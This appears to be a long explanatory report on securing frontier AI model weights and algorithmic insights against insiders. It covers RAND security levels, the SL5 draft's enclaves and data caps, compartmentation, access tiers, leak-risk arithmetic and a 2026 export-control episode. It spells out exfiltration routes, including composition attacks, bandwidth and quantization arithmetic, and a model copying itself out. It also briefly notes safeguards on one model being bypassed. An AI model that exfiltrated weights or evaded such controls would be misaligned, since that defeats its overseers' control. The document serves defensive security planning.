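Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out possible levels of security in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At one of the middle levels, people outside the core research team could not access a model's raw weights on their own unless they were granted an exception for business need. The core team would face that restriction only at a higher level. Later versions refer to RAND's security levels instead, which indicate roughly which attackers a model should be safe from, but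 not which employees can access today's models.

All three companies have therefore found it easier to restrict people who don't work directly on the models than people who do. The Defense Department had the same difficulty restricting its intelligence analysts.

### How many people have access

None of the three companies has published how many employees can access its most capable models' weights. The figures from the 2025 dispute, which ranged from 50 to 3,000 people, were an outsider's estimates of how many the footnote covered. Anthropic disclosed that 5.2 percent of its staff worked on security or closely related jobs in May 2025, but that doesn't help estimate how many people those staff have to watch.

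A single total also wouldn't show what kind of access each employee has. One might run experiments through a tool that never shows her the weights, another might log in to the machine that holds them, and a third might be able to copy them to new machines. Under Anthropic's definition all three could be sophisticated insiders, though the third is much more dangerous. The companies haven't published how often employees request access, how many requests a second person refuses, or whether anyone has tested the controls by having a trusted employee try to steal a model.

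An AI company could publish how many employees fall into each of the three groups and how many requests it refused in the past year. Anthropic withholds some security details because they would help an attacker, but these totals would help very little. The US government has published the number of people with security clearances, which is in the millions, and this doesn't seem to have helped spies much. If the number of employees who can copy weights fell while research continued, that would be good evidence that the company was enforcing need-to-know.

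## Designs for research on weights that cannot be copied out

A researcher who studies what happens inside a model has to run experiments on its weights but seldom needs to take a copy away. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that most people who use weights don't need to read them freely, so a company can give them software that runs the model and returns results without handing over the weights. On SIPRNet, by contrast, anyone who could read a cable could also download it.

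### RAND's five security levels

The levels that AI companies now refer to come from that study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined each level by the strongest attacker it should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000.
- **SL2:** a professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000, looking for easy targets.
- **SL3:** criminal groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and insiders.
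- **SL4:** most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse, but they treat insiders differently. RAND's example of an insider at SL3 is a senior member of the research team, and Anthropic excludes that kind of insider from the threats ASL-3 covers.

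At SL3, authorized users can reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard. The company also requires more than one person's approval for sensitive actions and gives fewer people access. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

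The experts disagreed about two of the most important measures against insider theft. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Some also thought that limits on outgoing data would be extremely useful and barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hinder researchers. RAND suggested that better interfaces would ease the dispute over how many people should have access, since the number who can use the weights matters less if very few can copy them.

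### Inside a Weight Enclave

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the first draft standard for SL5. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes about 100 engineers and other specialists from AI companies, government and data center firms. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

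Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive research on a network with no connection to the internet. That network would contain Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and every system that accesses them directly. Training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), running the model, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside it) would all take place in these enclaves. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility.

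An enclave runs only code that someone has tested and then signed cryptographically. The AI chips check the signature themselves, so a thief who has taken over the attached computer still can't run her own program on them. The draft also bars interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a line of code, sees the result and types another. The chips would not run Wget, or a few lines of code a researcher had written to do the same job.

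Signatures don't stop someone from combining approved programs to do something nobody approved. Suppose one signed program reads a small block of weights to check it for errors, and another writes short results to a log. Each is harmless alone, but if someone feeds the first one's output into the second enough times, the log will contain the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two defenses. The chips could accept operations only in an approved order, or the company could fuse several steps into one larger unit and verify that it leaks nothing, alone or combined with other units.

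Quicker experiments run outside the enclaves, on the rest of the isolated network, where confined machines with few privileges can run code that hasn't been through the full review. Thiergart and colleagues intend these machines mainly for AI models that write and run their own experiments, but a person could use them too. A researcher with an idea for a better training method could try it on a small model that afternoon, and would need the enclave only to test it on the company's best model.

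### Custodians and dual authorization

The draft requires dual authorization, which works like Anthropic's two-party control. Each company lists the actions that need it, emphasizing those that involve protected models or the keys that encrypt them. For any operation on weights, at least one of the two people authorizing it must be a custodian, someone at the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. The company can enforce dual authorization by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone.

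This is stricter than approval by a colleague on the same project, because a custodian's job is to guard the weights. But custodians and researchers who work together for a year will get to know each other, and a custodian may start to approve requests out of habit. The federal catalogue of security controls that the draft builds on suggests making collusion harder by rotating the duty, which would probably also reduce habitual approval.

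The company assigns every job a sensitivity level based on the job's access to protected models and critical systems. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access. Staff at levels 1 and 2 sign a nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. Staff at level 3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and staff at level 4 must also give notice of travel. Custodians, at level 5, accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

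Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, and for the top two levels investigators also interview the person and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, whereas the government long allowed five years between reviews for Top Secret clearances. But a company can use only sources lawfully open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this kind of vetting is "inherently limited" against the spies SL5 is supposed to stop.

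Monitoring and a quick response have to make up for this. The draft requires an insider threat program and quotes a passage from the federal catalogue that cites Executive Order 13587. According to that passage, conflicts with coworkers and lasting resentment often come before some kinds of insider crime. The draft also says a company should be able to suspend someone's access when warning signs appear, as Manning's unit could have done after the table incident.

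Every terminal on the isolated network, including those for quick experiments, must be in a hardened area that the draft calls a Red Zone. Two authorized people must be present there at all times, and anyone who isn't a custodian needs one as a continuous escort. An AI company with several hundred researchers would therefore have to make many of them custodians, which would enlarge the group it most wants to keep small, or employ many people to escort them. Escorts who don't understand the research also won't notice much. A later version of the draft will probably have to let researchers into the less sensitive rooms under less strict rules.

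### The cap on outbound data

If an insider gets past all of this, the last barrier is a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Anthropic's early egress limits use the same idea. In the draft, hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder can't raise it by taking over the software.

The cap on the outbound data rate works because models are so big. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, enough to fill about 2,900 CDs. Copying out the whole model at one gigabit per second would take 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At one megabit per second, it would take 185 days.

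The Iraq and Afghanistan war logs fitted on one CD. A full CD takes about an hour and a half to send at one megabit a second, so an upload limit that could delay the theft of a model's weights by six months would barely have delayed Manning. Such a limit can protect AI companies' most valuable file because the file is enormous.

A thief could cut the 185 days to about 46 by rounding each parameter from two bytes to half a byte, which usually leaves a model that still works fairly well. But the stolen data would fill the whole connection, and other users would complain that they couldn't get their results out long before the thief had finished. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity would need more than a year to copy the smaller file, and by then the company would probably have a better model.

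The cap also limits honest users, and the draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. That may not hold for a company that uses its best model heavily. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimated that a rack of 72 chips running a large model can produce text at up to about 1.4 megabytes a second. A cap high enough to allow that output would also let 2 terabytes out in about 16 days. A company running a hundred such racks in one enclave would need a cap a hundred times higher, which would let the same 2 terabytes out in about four hours.

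Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the outputs small. The enclave could delete a model's long working notes and send only its final answer, or add up results before sending them. The protected model could also send out a short experiment plan for weaker models outside to carry out. These measures would save a lot of capacity, but safety researchers sometimes want to read the working notes.

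Ordinary forms of training need far more bandwidth than the cap allows. When many machines train one model, they must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that one round of corrections takes up about 1.34 terabytes, with a new round roughly every ten seconds. At one megabit a second, sending a single round would take about four months. In their own small test, training sent about 100,000 times as much data between machines as running a model did. Training therefore has to stay inside an enclave, while people outside can still send questions and receive answers.

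### What it would cost an interpretability researcher

This design hinders interpretability research more than most work, because interpretability requires the weights and a lot of trial and error. A researcher typically loads a model in an interactive session, looks at the numbers it produces partway through its calculations, notices something odd and writes a few more lines of code to investigate. She might do this fifty times a day.

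To use an enclave, a researcher would write her code outside it and try the code on a less sensitive model. She would then send it for testing and signing, wait for it to run, and read whatever output the cap allowed. The draft sets no time limit for testing and signing. If they took a day for each step, a fifty-step investigation would take ten working weeks instead of one day, unless she could plan many of the steps in advance.

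The cap would also stop her from taking the raw data out to study. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of one), that comes to 3.2 megabytes per token, which would take 26 seconds to send at one megabit a second. The data for a 1,000-token document would take seven hours, even if nobody else was using the connection. She would have to do nearly all the analysis inside the enclave and take out only summaries and charts. That is fine when she knows what to look for, but it makes it harder to find something she didn't expect.

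The best remedy is probably for the company to approve one signed program that lets researchers choose which layers to record, which parts of the model to switch off and which statistics to compute, without writing new code. This seems to fit the draft's rules, which allow people to send requests into an enclave through an interface. A well-made program might cover most routine experiments and cut the wait to minutes.

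But a more capable tool more closely resembles the interactive coding the draft bans, and it offers more chances for a composition attack. A tool that can report any number inside the model can, with enough requests, report all of them. The cap would still limit how quickly the numbers got out, so a company with a very tight cap could allow a more flexible tool. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the defenses against composition attacks are feasible for interpretability.

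A researcher could do part of her work on smaller models outside the secure environment. Research on detecting deception, for example, can often begin there. But the results may not carry over to a company's newest model, so a company that wants to know whether that model behaves deceptively will eventually have to examine it directly.

### What the draft leaves open

The most basic gap is that Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap. They leave it out because it depends on the model and on how long the company wants a theft to take. That is reasonable for a general standard, but the arithmetic above shows how much the choice matters. A cap of one gigabit a second hardly protects the weights, while one megabit a second could cripple some research.

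They are also unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether the government will have to help through contracts, shared information or new laws. They haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens, and state privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring they want.

The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so a company that trains one model at several sites would have to move anything above the cap on encrypted drives. One idea, marked as speculative in the draft, is to train separately at each site and exchange corrections once a day by courier. Methods that need fewer exchanges already exist. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin made two machines exchange corrections only every 500 steps, the traffic between them fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But for a model with a trillion parameters, the courier's drive might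 have to hold about 2 terabytes, as much as the model itself. Removable media would then be back in daily use, and the company would depend on encryption and the couriers.

The chips aren't ready, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of the protections Thiergart and colleagues want, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attack, they note. Designing new security features into a chip takes years. Their draft also leaves out measures specifically against a company's own AI misbehaving, although it treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. A hardware cap would slow such a model as much as it would slow a person.

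Building one of these enclaves would answer many of these questions faster than another round of consultation. The team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers with leading AI companies, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's authors by the research program MATS. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, wants the government to help as well, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program on hardware, software, staff and facilities. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

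### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

An insider who can't take the model may still be able to take the knowledge of how to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, examines this problem. Algorithmic insights, such as a new model design or training recipe, can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

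A cap on outbound data doesn't protect an insight that fits on a page, because a page of text passes through a one-megabit connection in a fraction of a second. Leaking the insight may not even require a connection. Workshop participants told RAND that someone could have given away the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, in a casual conversation at a party. An idea's value also seems to have little to do with its size, so a company can't assume that its best ideas will be the hardest to leak.

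A company can also store its weights on a few guarded servers instead of laptops, but it can't do the same with an insight that exists in code, on a slide shown to managers and in the memories of thirty engineers. RAND's researchers think it may be impossible to isolate insights completely.

Stolen insights are harder to use than stolen weights, because someone with a training recipe still needs data, engineers and far more computing power to build a model. A disgruntled employee who wanted to put a dangerous model in the hands of amateurs would therefore do much more harm by leaking the weights. A rival AI company or a rich government might prefer the recipe, which it could use in every later model.

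Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their study on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, eight interviews and a literature search. Twenty experts contributed to the workshop, ten in person and ten by filling in worksheets. They rated how feasible each type of attack was for each class of attacker, and how well defenses would work. RAND's researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels where the defenses were too weak or stricter than necessary.

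The final list has 44 types of attack. The researchers took 38 from the 2024 study of weights and added six ways to steal insights, including eliciting secrets in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The experts were most worried about people, especially employees who reveal information by accident. They judged some attacks, such as using exposed passwords, feasible even for amateurs.

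This is a sensible way to collect professional judgment, but it doesn't measure how often these attacks happen or how well the defenses work. The panel also leaned heavily toward security. RAND's table of participants' expertise lists four people in security engineering, four in security leadership and only one in AI research. The panel was well placed to judge how a spy might get a secret, but less so to judge how the defenses would affect a research team.

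### Compartments at five levels

The study centers its plan on compartmentation because a company can't keep insights in one place. If each group knows only its own part, a spy who recruits one person or breaks into one account gets only that part and has to start again to get another.

RAND matched five insight security levels to the same five classes of attacker as before, and illustrated the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. In the example, another team has found a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

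| Level | Attacker it should stop | What happens to Dr. Chen's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | The team's leader gives her a summary, because she doesn't need the recipe. |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Someone inside the recipe's compartment writes a summary without the sensitive details. Software logs the transfer and alerts security. |
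| 4 | Most operations by leading states | Two people approve the transfer. Her copy carries a unique mark, and software restricts what she can do with anything she writes from it. |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a drive. |

What she learns changes most at level 2, where she stops seeing the recipe. This is ordinary need-to-know, which depends on a team leader's judgment instead of special technology. From level 2 up, she gets roughly the same summary, with better protection and a longer wait. A company could therefore get much of the benefit at little expense, but a team leader's judgment won't stop an insider who asks several colleagues for slightly more than she needs. The monitoring at level 3 is meant to catch that pattern.

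The example is a little too convenient because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask. If the summary raised another question, she would have to send a second request through the same channel. She would also never see a mistake in the recipe that only a data specialist would notice.

### The price of the top levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to cost little, and think most AI companies may already take many of the measures. Level 3 starts to interfere with work, because it bans personal devices and removable media from AI research and requires formal compartments, each with its own nondisclosure agreement. Defense contractors already work under similar rules.

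Level 4 would require researchers to get approval for travel abroad, report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and let the company review papers and social media posts that touch on sensitive work. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. Guards could search them as they left secure rooms. Anyone working on sensitive insights would have to give up AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers.

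One measure at level 4 is to plant slightly altered versions of the company's training recipes and watch for them to appear elsewhere, which would help identify a leaker. This could damage the research directly, because an honest researcher might waste weeks on an altered recipe unless the company chose changes that didn't affect the results.

At level 5, staff might have to live on the site or next to it, and they couldn't work on insights remotely. The company would admit only people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies employ. Staff in one of the most sensitive compartments couldn't belong to a second compartment at the same time and might have to wait before moving to another. RAND's researchers consider this especially hard for AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

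The experts mostly agreed that these measures would be burdensome and that stopping a determined state would take something like them. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the burden. The study doesn't settle this, and it describes the burdens without estimating how much they would slow a project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights to protect and from whom.

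A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. In RAND's example, the weights are at level 4 and the insights at level 2. Researchers could then discuss most of their ideas fairly freely with colleagues who had a use for them, while the weights stayed behind hardware that none of them could override.

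## Weighing research access against compartmentation at an AI lab

On SIPRNet, permission to read a cable was also permission to copy it. An AI company can grant such powers separately.

### Four permissions

A company can grant any of these without granting the others:

- Query: send the model questions and read its answers.
- Run approved code: start a vetted program that works on the weights and returns results.
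- Change: fine-tune the model or edit its weights, while the altered version stays on guarded machines.
- Copy out: take away a file of weights that works elsewhere.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort access in a similar way in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They list seven types, including querying a model, reading its internals and changing them. Their "read" type covers both a researcher who records what happens inside the model and one who can download the weights. The two pose very different risks, so it makes sense to split the type in two.

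Manning and Teixeira could both have done their jobs with narrower access. The table gives the least permission that should be enough for some common tasks at an AI company.

| Task | Least permission | When the task needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating what a model can do | Query, sometimes on a version without safeguards | Run approved code, if the test looks at the model's internal activity |
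| Interpretability | Run approved code | Change, if the experiment involves retraining the model |
| Fine-tuning | Change, on a duplicate that stays inside the enclave | Approval from a second person before customers get the result |
| Infrastructure repair | None, using a harmless test model | Supervised access, if the fault appears only with the real weights |
| Moving a model to a new data center | Copy out, but only in encrypted form | Two other people release the key at the new site |

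No one in the table needs to be able to take a usable copy of the model on their own. Even the person who moves the model works with a file she can't open.

The other permissions also carry risks. Someone with query access can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft by this route as medium. They consider permission to modify a model the riskiest type of access overall, because someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. A company that grants this permission freely therefore needs to keep researchers' copies separate from the version customers use.

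Repair is probably the hardest task to restrict. A technician with full control of a machine can often get around the software that separates permissions, so the company has to rely on encryption and on chips that run only approved programs.

### A risk sum

Suppose that everyone who can copy out the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in any given year, and that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

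1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This comes to about 9.5 percent a year with 1,000 people and about 0.2 percent with 20. Over five years, the figures are 39 percent and 1 percent.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration and may well be too high. The State Department's cable database was open to SIPRNet's 400,000 to 500,000 users for about four years before Manning copied it. If the number of users was steady, that is one known bulk theft in about 1.8 million user-years, a rate 180 times lower. At that rate, 1,000 people would give a risk of about 0.06 percent a year. The true rate for a leading model could be higher, because spies conceal their thefts and the model is worth far more to a thief than a set of cables. The absolute figures are therefore very uncertain, but at either rate the larger group is roughly 50 times as risky as the smaller one.

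The assumption that employees leak independently is also doubtful, because a bitter dispute over the company's direction could make many of them more likely to leak in the same year. Suppose that nobody would leak in nine years out of ten, and that everyone's chance in the tenth is 1 in 1,000. Each person's average chance is still 1 in 10,000, but the average annual risk of at least one leak among 1,000 people falls to 6.3 percent because the leaks would cluster. In the bad year, the risk is 63 percent. A company in the middle of such a dispute should therefore give little weight to its long-run average.

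If a company cuts the number of people who can copy the weights from 1,000 to 20, a foreign intelligence agency can concentrate on those 20. If that raises each person's chance of leaking to 1 in 200, the chance that at least one of them leaks is back at 9.5 percent. A smaller group therefore only helps if the company also protects and watches its members more closely, which is affordable for 20 people.

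Requiring two people to approve each copy also helps, but how much depends on the second person. If a theft required two people who had each independently decided to steal, the yearly risk from a group of 20 would be about 1 in 500,000. But the second person is more likely to be a colleague who trusts the thief than another thief. If that colleague wrongly approves one bad request in ten, the rule cuts the risk only tenfold. A company with this rule and 1,000 people able to copy the weights would then have a risk of about 1 percent a year, five times that of a company with 20 such people and no rule.

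A lab weighing research access against compartmentation should also consider AI agents, since they can act with legitimate credentials and improvise, as Schuett (2026) warned in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants each agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to Neely (2026) in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*. This matters more because a thousand agents running on one model may share the same flaw.

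The same reasoning can help a company decide about one person. She should be able to copy out the weights only if

*V* > *p* × *H*

where *V* is the yearly value of the work she could do with a copy but not with the approved tools, *p* is her yearly chance of leaking, and *H* is the harm from a leak. If a leak would do $10 billion of harm and *p* is 1 in 10,000, her copy has to add more than $1 million of research a year. At the SIPRNet rate it has to add only about $5,600, and plenty of researchers could claim that much in saved time.

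Nobody knows *p* well enough to settle such cases, but a company can greatly reduce *V* by providing good approved tools. A copy then adds almost nothing, and the company can refuse to allow one without knowing *p*. A company will also tend to underestimate *H*, because much of the harm would fall on people outside it.

### The case for broad access

The best argument for broad access comes from safety research. Hurel and colleagues cite work by Stephen Casper and others arguing that testers who see only a model's answers can misidentify what causes its behavior. When more researchers can look inside a model, it is also more likely that one of them will notice something nobody had thought to test for.

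This is a good argument for letting many people run approved code. It is a much weaker argument for letting them copy the weights, since researchers can study a model's internals without taking a copy.

Speed is the harder problem. Having someone review and sign each program slows everyone, but some people much more than others. An engineer who trains models can submit one long job and leave it running, while an interpretability researcher may want to try fifty small things in a day. Strict rules could therefore slow research on a model's dangers more than work on its capabilities. A company can reduce this effect by building flexible tools for safety researchers first and putting their code at the front of the review queue, and those researchers have a fair complaint if it won't.

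Broad access also lets staff notice wrongdoing. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Employees who could see only their own project would probably have found such lapses harder to spot.

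But they didn't need a copy of the weights to spot them. Manning's documents were the evidence of what she wanted to expose. The public can learn very little from a file of weights about whether a company hid a bad test result, whereas an email or a test report can prove it. Limits on copying weights therefore hardly hinder a whistleblower, but compartments around test results and incident reports could hinder her a great deal. A company that wants its staff to catch its mistakes should keep those records widely readable internally, even though some of them would embarrass it if they leaked.

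### The case for compartments

Supporters of compartmentation point out that no company can tell which employee will betray it. Manning and Teixeira both passed background checks, and Anthropic's current security standard does not cover theft by insiders with access to the weights. A company that can't reliably stop such insiders can still limit how many people have access and how much each could take. Compartmentation also protects staff, because a spy has little reason to bribe or threaten an employee who can't get what the spy wants.

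The recording device made the case for compartmentation more urgent. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who said it showed why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That may be right, but a microphone in a conference room picks up plans and ideas, and controls on access to weights would not prevent that. The device is a better argument for limiting which employees discuss which topics.

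The best argument against compartmentation is the 9/11 Commission's point that nobody knows in advance who will need a piece of information. If one team has found that a training method makes models deceptive, and another team is about to use that method, a compartment between them could do real damage. The lab could keep an index that shows every researcher which projects exist and lets them ask for details, much as the State Department once proposed for its cables. But an index won't help someone who doesn't know what to look for, so a few senior safety staff should probably be able to read the material in every compartment.

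This reply is much stronger for ideas than for weights, because researchers have to know an idea to use it but can use weights without having a copy. Limits on copying therefore give a company most of the benefit of compartments for its weights with fairly little disruption to research, but it has no similar substitute for its ideas.

### Where the comparison with SIPRNet fails

A single cable is useful on its own, as the one about the Icelandic bank dispute showed, and 8 percent of the cables would still have given WikiLeaks about 20,000 documents to publish. A fragment of a model is nearly worthless because every answer depends on numbers spread throughout the file, so a thief with 8 percent of the weights could not run the model.

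There are exceptions. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who stole part of a commercial language model, and a part can reveal something about the design. Fine-tuning can also produce a small file of changes that works on top of a model anyone can download. A thief could easily carry off such a file, so a company should guard it as closely as it guards ideas.

Dividing a model's weights can greatly improve security because a fragment is worth so little on its own. A company could encrypt a model in eight pieces and give each key to a different person, so that a spy who recruited seven of them would still have no working model. If the cables Manning leaked had been divided among eight people, one leaker could still have disclosed an eighth of them.

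The role-based access that the Pentagon planned works poorly for model weights, because a company can't divide a model by subject. The Army could have given an Iraq analyst only the cables about Iraq, but a researcher who wants to know how a model answers questions about Iraq needs the whole model. The company therefore has to restrict what people can do with the weights.

The harm from a leak also differs. The military could warn the Afghans named in the war logs, and reports of firefights went out of date within days. A company whose weights are on the internet has no specific people to warn and can't get the file back, and the model may stay useful to criminals for years. Preventing the copying is therefore more important than identifying the thief afterwards, which is mostly what the government's computer logs did.

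### The order of 12 June 2026

For about two weeks in 2026, the US government barred foreign staff at Anthropic from using the company's newest models. Although the ban wasn't meant to address insider threats, it is the closest thing to a test of what happens when an AI company suddenly has to cut off a large group of employees from its models.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organizations for cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

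US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement also covered people who only sent the models questions over the internet, which the law firm called novel because the Commerce Department had long advised that using software remotely isn't an export.

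The government didn't publish the letter, so it's unclear exactly which employees it covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) referred to "any foreign national". Mayer Brown used the term "foreign person", which in export law usually excludes permanent residents. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that one prominent researcher was exempt because he had a green card.

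Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to the order taking effect immediately and the company having no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to remove the models, according to New York Times reporting cited in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

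The restrictions on staff ended in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations from the controls on Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June. Because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a model, the first step probably restored most of the access a foreign researcher at Anthropic needed.

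Very little is known about the effect on research. NDTV described confused employees asking one another what to believe, but neither NDTV nor Anthropic said how many experiments were delayed or abandoned. Most other evidence is prediction. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, noted that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals and thought that applying such a rule to every company might make it illegal to develop leading models. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected many Chinese-born researchers to go home, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A permanent rule might have had these effects, but two weeks was too short to show them. Anthropic depends on foreign talent, since it listed US immigration policy as a risk when it prepared to sell shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Trump's immigration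 policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*.

Gloster, an industry source, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that a blunt restriction can "push workarounds into less transparent channels". For example, an excluded researcher might ask an American colleague to run her experiments under his account, and the logs would then record her work under his name.

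Nationality is a poor test of insider risk. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans. Foreign governments may be able to pressure their own citizens more easily, particularly those with family at home, so nationality has some relevance for the few people who can copy weights. But the order treated querying the model the same as copying its weights.

The shutdown also showed that a company that can't tell its users apart may have to cut off all of them. The State Department had cut off all of SIPRNet in 2010 for much the same reason. After the order, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed internal controls for checking users' nationality. A company that already records who holds each permission could suspend one group's copying rights in minutes and let everyone else keep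 working.

### Outside researchers

Companies also give access to people they don't employ, such as the independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities before release. These groups can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not find. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define "sufficient".

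To make that question easier to answer, Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025, drew on 39 experts in all, and produced a matrix that rates each type of access against each type of risk. A high rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. For model theft, they rate reading the model's internals as high, and querying it, changing it and using the computers it runs on as medium.

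The ratings are the experts' judgments. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an obvious interest in how much outsiders can see, supported the project. Still, the report doesn't seem hostile to outside testing, since it argues that shared rules would let companies grant more access.

The high rating for reading depends on what "reading" allows. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone then posted the full weights on a file-sharing network. They class this as accidental exposure. But Meta had let outsiders hold copies, and when many people have copies, only one of them has to be careless or dishonest for the weights to leak. If those researchers had instead run approved code on Meta's machines, they could have done much of the same work without receiving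 the weights.

The report recommends that kind of arrangement, with recorded sessions, logins that expire automatically and protected environments that don't allow exports. Under the earlier assumption of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, five testers who could copy the weights for six weeks would add a risk of about 1 in 17,000. If their logins didn't expire and the company forgot to close their accounts, they would add nearly nine times as much risk every year.

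Requiring approval for code creates a problem for outside testers that employees don't have, because the company learns what the test is when it reviews the program. It could then train the model to pass the test, or cite security to refuse a test that might embarrass it. A government institute or another outside body could review the program instead, checking only whether it could leak the weights and keeping the test secret. The company may be reluctant to trust that body with its security, but otherwise the public would have to trust a test that the company saw in advance.
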